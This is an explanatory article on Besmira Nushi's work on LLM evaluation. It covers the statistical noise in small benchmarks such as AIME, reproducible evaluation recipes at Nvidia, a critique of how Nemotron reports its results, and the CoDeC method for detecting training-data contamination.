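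The report was more critical of the AIME 2025 benchmark. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Over 50 runs, the scores of a smaller model derived from R1 ranged from 30% to 70%, and those of o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points, enough to reverse the order of two models.

This casts doubt on the AIME 2025 figures in the scaling study, which were averages of five runs. With 50 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 58.7% to 53%, and R1 from 56.0% to 70.4%. The two models were therefore not as evenly matched as they had seemed when the team compared their token use. Chance alone can't plausibly explain R1's increase, since its single runs typically varied by only about four points. Something in the test settings or the version of R1 probably changed as well.

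For most other comparisons, Abdin and colleagues reused the scaling study's evaluation logs, which is why R1's scores on Omni-MATH and GPQA are identical in both reports. Eureka's logs cover each prompt on each run, and Microsoft published them with the code. Outsiders can use them to look for answers that the software scored wrongly, or to study a model's errors without paying to run it again. However, reusing the logs also carries any mistakes in them into the next comparison.

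Openness was especially useful here because Microsoft was testing its own model with its own software. The team picked the version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus that scored highest on AIME 2024, so its 81.3% on that benchmark probably slightly overstates its ability. AIME 2025 was a fairer test in this respect, since its problems came out after the team had finalised the training data.

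## Where did she go after Microsoft, and what has she worked on there?

Nushi moved to the chipmaker Nvidia between May and October 2025. On 1 May, she was still announcing Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models on Bluesky. An October paper she co-wrote, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), lists her affiliation as Nvidia. She does not seem to have publicly announced or explained the move. Her Bluesky profile mentions "Responsible AI" at Nvidia but no job title.

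ML Anthology's *Nushi, Besmira* page lists that paper and two others at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. One is about agents that operate computers, and the other is about signals inside reasoning models. Vidhisha Balachandran, who worked with Nushi at Microsoft, co-wrote both, so the work may have begun there.

The latest record of her at Nvidia is from October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two of the company's language models, lists her among several hundred contributors, alphabetically and without roles, so it does not show what she did.

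### Her criticism of benchmark reporting

In April 2025, while still at Microsoft, Nushi complained that "we keep showing numbers on tiny datasets with no error bars". She cited the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, where she said accuracy varied a lot even between experiments with five repeats.

The standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that gets 80% of AIME's 30 questions right, it is:

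√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 percentage points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 66% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 1,600 questions.

Repeating the test removes only part of this uncertainty. A model that solves the same 24 of 30 problems every time will always score 80%, but might do better or worse on 30 new ones. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise when they all answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every model's score.

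In August, Nushi posted about "chart crimes" without naming a company. She said that besides having distorted axes, charts left out competitors and error bars, and that developers were not open about the tools and code behind their scores.

### NeMo Evaluator and the published recipes

In December 2025, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model with 31.6 billion parameters, along with its training recipe and most of its training data. Two days later, a guide titled *The Open Evaluation Standard* appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It explains how to rerun the model's evaluation with NeMo Evaluator, Nvidia's open-source evaluation software. Nushi was the third of the guide's ten authors.

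The guide came with an evaluation recipe, meaning the prompts, settings, software versions and scoring rules needed to rerun the tests. At Microsoft, Nushi's team had released logs of models' answers. Outsiders who have the model can also use a recipe to generate new answers.

Grzegorz Chlebus, another of the guide's authors, described a preview of a newer version of the software at a conference in April 2026. According to Chlebus (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, it works as follows:

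1. An environment supplies a question and the expected answer.
2. The model responds. If it needs to run code, it does so in a sandbox, which is sealed off from other systems.
3. The environment checks the response.
4. A scoring layer calculates the average, a confidence interval and separate results for each category.

One of Chlebus's slides contrasts a score of "72% overall" with a breakdown of 87% on algebra and 34% on geometry. Nushi had promoted this kind of breakdown, called disaggregated evaluation, at Microsoft.

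Chlebus also gave an example of how a score can depend on details that few people would think to report. Nvidia was testing an unreleased model on AA-LCR, a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, on a computer cluster that limited how long each job could run. When a job ran out of time, the next one skipped the finished questions and restarted the unfinished ones. Slow questions could therefore get two or three attempts while quick ones got one, and two runs of the same model produced different scores. A recipe that listed only prompts and model settings would not have revealed the cause.

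A successful rerun confirms that the published model gets roughly the published score under the published settings, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia tried other settings first and published the ones that scored highest. If the training data included the test questions, a rerun will reproduce the inflated score. Some tests also use another company's model to judge answers. Arena-Hard-V2, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so nobody could repeat that test exactly if OpenAI withdrew the model.

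### Do Nvidia's own reports meet her criticisms?

The technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is open about the tools and code used to test the model. For three benchmarks that Nvidia had not yet added to its open tools, it used the benchmarks' own public code. For the next model, Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's *Stage 4* guide includes a recipe for only some of the benchmarks, and a separate document covers the full set.

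The report does less well on error bars and competitors. Its main results table has no error bars, even for AIME 2025, where Nemotron 3 Nano scored 89.1% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 91.7%. That 2.6-point gap is smaller than the 3.3 points one question is worth.

The table has only two competitors, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Chlebus counted the comparisons in seven model releases, and the two Nemotron models had the fewest, with two each. The others had between three and six.

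Rerunning the tests cannot settle the comparison with those two competitors either, because Nvidia did not measure most of their scores itself. It used each developer's official figure where there was one, then figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and ran some of the remaining tests itself. Nvidia (2025) explained on the model card that an asterisk marks the scores it measured. Only about a quarter of the competitors' scores in the report have one. The rest may reflect different prompts or settings.

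The text of *Nemotron 3 Nano* also overstates the results in its table by describing the model as ahead of both competitors in all categories. In the table, Qwen3 leads on general knowledge (80.9% to 78.3%), and both competitors lead by wide margins on MMLU-ProX, a set of questions in many languages (77.6% and 69.1% to 59.5%).

By October 2026, Nvidia's reporting had improved. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares the Super model with six others, although one is Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia ran the tests itself, using the same prompts, tools and number of repeats for every model, and generally stated how many runs it had averaged. It used a different open-source program, NeMo Gym, and again published the settings and a tutorial.

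It reported unfavourable results, with Nemotron 3.5 Super coming first in only one of the main table's 39 rows. However, all the competitors are open models, and closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were used only to grade some of the answers. Outsiders also cannot rerun everything, since one chat benchmark is internal to Nvidia and the Super model's score on one test with tools came from a separate internal system.

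The main table still has no error bars. The model came first only on GraphWalks, where each question is about a network described in a long prompt. It led by 1.3 points on 950 prompts that each model attempted once. Each score could have a standard error of up to about one point, so the lead may be due to chance.

The report does include confidence intervals for Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Nemotron 3.5 Super's rating there was 1420 ± 12 and a Qwen3.5 model's was 1416 ± 4, so the votes do not show which is better. The intervals came from Arena, which runs the votes, not from Nvidia.

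### CoDeC: looking for contamination in the model

Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark material or closely related material. A contaminated model can score well from memory, and outsiders can rarely check the training data because many developers do not disclose it. Zawalski and colleagues, including Nushi, therefore developed CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) to look for signs of contamination in the model itself.

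It relies on how a model's confidence changes when the model is given another example from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, the example provides information about style and format, and the model usually becomes more confident about the text that follows. A model trained on the dataset has already learned the style, and the extra example can disrupt what it has memorised and make it less confident.

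CoDeC turns this into a score in four steps:

1. Give the model one item from the dataset and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Average the logarithms of these probabilities.
2. Put another item from the same dataset, chosen at random, in front of the first. Measure the first item's tokens again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. A negative result means that the added item made the model less confident.
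4. Repeat for every item. The score is the percentage of items with a negative result.

The model does not answer any questions in this process. In their experiments, the team ignored the first ten tokens of each item because the switch between texts could distort the result there. They then averaged the change over five random choices of the added item.

Here is an invented example with five items. The averages are negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence.

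| Item | Alone | After another item | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.40 | −1.21 | +0.19 |
| B | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.07 |
| C | −2.10 | −1.80 | +0.30 |
| D | −1.60 | −1.45 | +0.15 |
| E | −1.25 | −1.19 | +0.06 |

Confidence fell for one item in five, so the score is 20%. The size of each change does not affect the score, which makes it easier to compare models.

The team demonstrated the effect on Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. A school mathematics problem about ticket prices made the model more confident about a problem on class sizes, from a dataset it had not been trained on. Of two physics abstracts from its training data, the first made it less confident about nearly every token of the second.

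### How well it worked

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. For each model, they collected datasets it had trained on and others that had appeared too late to be included. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Method | What it measures | AUC |
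|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Share of items on which added context lowers confidence | 99.9% |
| Zlib ratio | How predictable the text is, adjusted for how well it compresses | 89.6% |
| Min-K% | How predictable the least likely tokens are | 78.5% |
| Vanilla loss | How predictable the text is on average | 75.7% |

These figures are for whole datasets. They do not mean that CoDeC can tell whether a model has seen a particular question.

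Some of the separation in this comparison could also come from differences between kinds of text, because the training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. A second experiment is more convincing on this point because it used the same datasets before and after training. The team trained four models further on chosen datasets, including some the models had not seen, and the scores rose above 90% each time. But this was concentrated training on one dataset, and a benchmark that appears once among trillions of tokens may have a weaker effect.

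CoDeC can also give early warning of a benchmark leak. During the training of OLMo 7B, another open model, the scores for training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 477,000. A developer who saw such a rise for a benchmark could look for the leak before spending most of the training budget.

About 100 items are enough for a stable score, but AIME has only 30. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be about 9 points, so the method is also unreliable on the tiny test sets that Nushi complained about.

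### Why a high score is not proof

Training on material that resembles a benchmark can also produce a high score. Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on altered or partial versions of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and its score on the original questions rose sharply. Training on some MMLU questions also raised a model's score on others it had not seen. A high score is therefore evidence that a model knows a dataset's patterns, whether it learned them from the benchmark, from paraphrases or from similar questions written by another model.

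Very varied datasets can score up to 60% even when they are new to a model, because a random item gives little information about the next one and acts as noise. The team treats scores above 80% as a warning, those between 60% and 80% as ambiguous, and lower ones as no evidence of contamination. It also recommends comparing several models on the same dataset, since one that scores far above the rest is suspicious even below 80%.

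The method does not work for some models. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two competitors in the Nemotron 3 Nano report, scored above 99% on every dataset. The team found that heavy training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text, so its confidence fell even when the added text was identical to the item.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is clean either. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent from the training text can lower the score, even for training data. CoDeC also needs access to token probabilities, which makes it harder to use on closed models.

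The team applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, and most scored well below the warning level. One exception was Nvidia's own Llama-Nemotron-Nano 4B, which had high scores on several benchmarks. The much larger Llama-Nemotron-Ultra 253B stayed below 20% on all of them. Larger models generally scored lower, which the team attributed to less reliance on memorised patterns.

For its newest models, Nvidia also searched the training data directly. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it compared the data from the later stages of training with 30 benchmarks, looking for shared wording and similar meaning, and used a language model to judge the likely matches. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of that data, which matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks. In a test with altered copies of benchmark questions, the language model identified 87.5% of those from one benchmark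 and 79.1% from another. Some rewritten questions therefore probably remain in the data, which is one reason to test the finished model with CoDeC as well.
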